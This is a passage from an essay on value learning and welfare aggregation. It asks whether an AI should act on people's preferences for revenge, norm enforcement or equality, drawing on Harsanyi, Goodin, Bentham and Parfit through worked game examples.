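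For example, suppose two people with Rosa's desire for revenge have each stolen 20 pence from the other, and an AI can fine each of them 30 pence without charging a fee. Each would lose 30 pence and get revenge they value at 36 pence, so both want the AI to impose both fines. An AI that ignores revenge will refuse, and both people will consider that outcome worse. But the fines would leave both poorer, and the theorem doesn't show that satisfied revenge makes up for this. The theorem holds for any consistent utility functions, including ones from which a designer has already removed revenge.

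Counting intense preferences in full also rewards people for having them. De Vita adapts an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which one person is content with water and soybean flour while another is miserable without fine wine. A rule that aims to make them equally satisfied has to give more to the wine drinker. With revenge, most of the loss from satisfying the victim's taste falls on the thief. An AI that added up utilities would fine a thief in Game E if his victim had a ρ above about 0.067, but not for the same theft from a victim with Rosa's ρ of 0.06.

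The most serious problem is that the retaliation term has no upper limit. After a theft of 20 pence, each penny the thief loses is worth 1.2 pence to Rosa. If he has £1,000 in savings and the AI can fine him for free, taking all of it adds £1,200 of revenge and subtracts only the £1,000 he loses, so the AI would take everything. Few people would defend that, and the 30-pence fines from which the learner estimated ρ are no evidence that Rosa would want it. People also have to pay fees and face retaliation when they punish. An AI may face neither, so a motive that did little damage in people could do much more in an AI.

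### Which preferences are antisocial?

According to de Vita, Harsanyi excluded "all clearly anti-social preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice" from social welfare because he held that utilitarian morality rests on compassion. In Harsanyi's view, someone who bears ill will towards others still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality doesn't.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a similar procedure in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. He argued that we count people's preferences because we respect people, and that the same respect gives us a reason to ignore a preference for degrading someone. Laundering removes such preferences before anyone adds them up. Liberal constitutions instead let people want what they like and use rights to block some of the results. De Vita mentions the attitude that prisoners are better off dead,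 which a charter of rights can make harmless without anyone having to measure or classify it. A developer could similarly cap the fines an AI may impose. This would save the thief's £1,000, but the AI would still take revenge up to the limit.

Someone has to decide which motives are antisocial before they can be excluded. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, which enforces social norms. Lena's 15 pence of retaliation could fit either category, because she wants to harm someone, but only because he deliberately robbed her. The AI will leave the thief alone if the designer classes her motive as malice, and fine him if the designer classes it as a demand for justice. More data on Lena's choices wouldn't help, because the designer already knows what she does and is deciding how to judge it.

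Harsanyi's writing shows how hard it is to decide which motives to exclude. He lists resentment among the excluded motives, but in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he remarks that we have good reasons to resent a bad teacher. The two statements are compatible, since a feeling can be reasonable without deserving weight in public decisions. But then calling resentment "antisocial" doesn't explain why we should exclude it.

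In a note to the same paper, Harsanyi goes further and excludes all external preferences (roughly, people's wishes about what happens to others) from social welfare. This rule requires less judgement about motives. It also prevents double counting, since a stranger's loss would otherwise count once for the stranger and again for everyone who sympathises. But it excludes Nora's wish to protect strangers from theft as well as Rosa's wish for revenge. If only each player's own money then counts, the theft in Game B does not reduce welfare, because it moves 20 pence from one player to the other and leaves the total at 100. An AI that adds up money has no reason to prevent it. The designer would have to protect victims separately, for example with a rule that people may keep what they have.

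A designer can also remove concern for victims by mistake. Nora punishes only to enforce the rule against theft, but a learner without a norm term would attribute her punishments to retaliation and a dislike of inequality between other people. If the designer then switches off retaliation, Nora's AI will still pay to fine a thief who robs a stranger in Game F but will do nothing about one who robs Nora in Game B.

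### Desert and deterrence

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, whether or not any good comes of it. In an extreme example, Kant argued that if the people of an island decided to disband their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. Many people seem to share some of this attitude, since they pay to fine someone who will never know about it.

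However, what a thief deserves can't depend on how angry his victim is, and victims punish more than onlookers do. A retributivist could accept a model's norm term as rough evidence of what people think a thief deserves, but not the extra weight that comes from being the victim. She would also reject the £1,000 fine, because desert limits punishment as well as requiring it. Her AI would need a term that is highest when the fine fits the offence, and somebody would have to decide which fine fits.

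Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, held that all punishment is an evil in itself, justified only if it prevents a greater evil. On this view, the AI should keep the deterrence term and drop the rest. Crockett and colleagues lend this position some support, warning that people who enjoy punishing for its own sake may keep doing it where it has little future benefit. They also cite a declaration by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency that sentencing should not be based on revenge and retribution.

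Deterrence alone doesn't protect the innocent. In the combined utility, the retaliation and norm terms include the factor I, which is zero when the target did nothing on purpose. The deterrence term, δ·k·p, has no such factor. Suppose a computer gives a player 20 pence of someone else's money, and onlookers wrongly believe that he stole it. Fining him would deter them as much as fining a real thief would. An AI that cared only about deterrence would fine him if it expected the fine to prevent enough theft. A designer who removes retaliation therefore still has to require that the target did something wrong.

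A second objection is that an AI which punishes only when punishment does good can't make a credible threat. If it will meet a thief only once, a fine after the theft prevents nothing, so the AI won't impose it, and a thief who knows this will steal. People who want revenge can make credible threats because everyone expects them to punish. Consequentialists can answer by judging rules instead of single acts, as Harsanyi does. An AI that deals with thousands of people can announce a modest fixed fine for theft and always impose it. It could then deter thieves without wanting anyone to suffer, as long as the thieves have heard of the rule.

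### What would Lena endorse on reflection?

Idealising views count what people would want if they knew and thought enough. Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A patient with pneumonia may ask for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one, but his informed preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi also holds that a drug addict who decides after careful thought that he wants to quit really does prefer to quit, even if he keeps giving in to the urge.

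This approach removes wishes for revenge that rest on a mistake. Some of the people who cut a partner's bonus for dividing work unfairly didn't know that the partner had no fair option. Harsanyi also notes that we may resent a stranger because his accent reminds us of a bad teacher. Better information would probably end both kinds of hostility. But Lena's thief did rob her, and she may still want to punish him after thinking it over. An idealising view then has to count her wish, unless it also includes an exclusion rule.

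It is also hard to find out what people would endorse. Crockett and colleagues found that punishers rarely said they wanted retribution, even though many paid for it. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise this motive or may not want to admit it. Someone who is ashamed of a motive has, in a sense, already rejected it, but someone unaware of it has made no judgement. Claessens and colleagues found that self-reports matched behaviour for egalitarians and norm-enforcers, but not clearly for avengers, of whom there were very few.

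People may also want something other than the offender's loss. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* cites a 2014 study by Funk and colleagues, in which punishers were more satisfied when the offender gave them feedback afterwards. His response shouldn't have mattered if they had only wanted him to suffer. So Lena might accept an acknowledgement instead of a fine, although feeling satisfied with a punishment isn't the same as endorsing it.

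Critics think idealising brings paternalism back. De Vita warns that policymakers could start from what they want and then declare it everyone's true preference. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to Harsanyi's exclusion of decisions made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath argues that applying the theory would violate one of its own principles and threaten individual liberty. The exclusion would probably cover a furious victim's decision to punish, even though her fury may be a reasonable response to what happened. Harsanyi admits that observers must rely on the best information they have, so two AIs with different information could disagree about what Lena really wants.

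A developer can reduce this danger by showing Lena the estimated weights and asking which of them the AI should act on. The AI can also decline to take revenge for her without stopping her from taking it herself. Harsanyi makes a similar distinction when he says that he needn't buy an alcoholic another drink but has no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. The case for refusing to help is stronger with revenge than with drinking, because revenge harms someone else.

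### Is levelling down any better?

If a designer switches off retaliation but keeps the dislike of inequality, perhaps because it sounds more respectable, the AI could still reduce people's payoffs without leaving anyone with more money. After a theft in Game E, Tom the egalitarian pays to change the payoffs from 50 and 70 pence to 40 each. He would do the same to a stranger who was merely lucky.

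Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit pointed out that if inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help no one. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts this implication but replies that an outcome can be better in one respect and still much worse overall.

For an AI, the answer depends on how much weight it gives each person's interests. If it counts the lucky stranger's 30 pence as well as the 10-pence fee, closing the 20-pence gap has to be worth more than 40 pence to the poorer player, which requires an α above 2. Tom's α is only 1, but Fehr and Schmidt suggest that 10% of people have an α of 4. An AI that counted such a person's preferences in full would destroy the stranger's money.

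Harsanyi's exclusion of envy could rule this out, but the designer would again have to interpret the motive. Wanting a richer stranger to have less looks like envy in someone poorer than the stranger and like fairness in an onlooker. Claessens and colleagues found that people who wanted to bring those lower on the social ladder "up a peg" were more likely to follow the egalitarian strategy. Some egalitarians may therefore have preferred to raise the poorer player, which the games didn't allow. However, when Dawes and colleagues let people raise incomes as well as reduce them, people did both, so a lack of alternatives can't explain all levelling down.

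Parfit's alternative was to give priority to people who are worse off, without valuing equality itself. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's payoffs, so that a penny counts for more when its owner has less. After the theft in Game E, the total is about 15.4. Fining the thief lowers it to 12.6, while moving 10 pence from him to the victim raises it slightly to 15.5. An AI that maximized this total would redistribute money but never destroy it just to close a gap.

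The same formula rates the theft in Game B as an improvement. When the poorer player takes 20 pence, the payoffs change from 70 and 30 to 50 each, and the total rises from 13.8 to 14.1. A designer who thinks the victim has a legitimate complaint has to add a rule against theft, even if the AI has no wish to avenge her.
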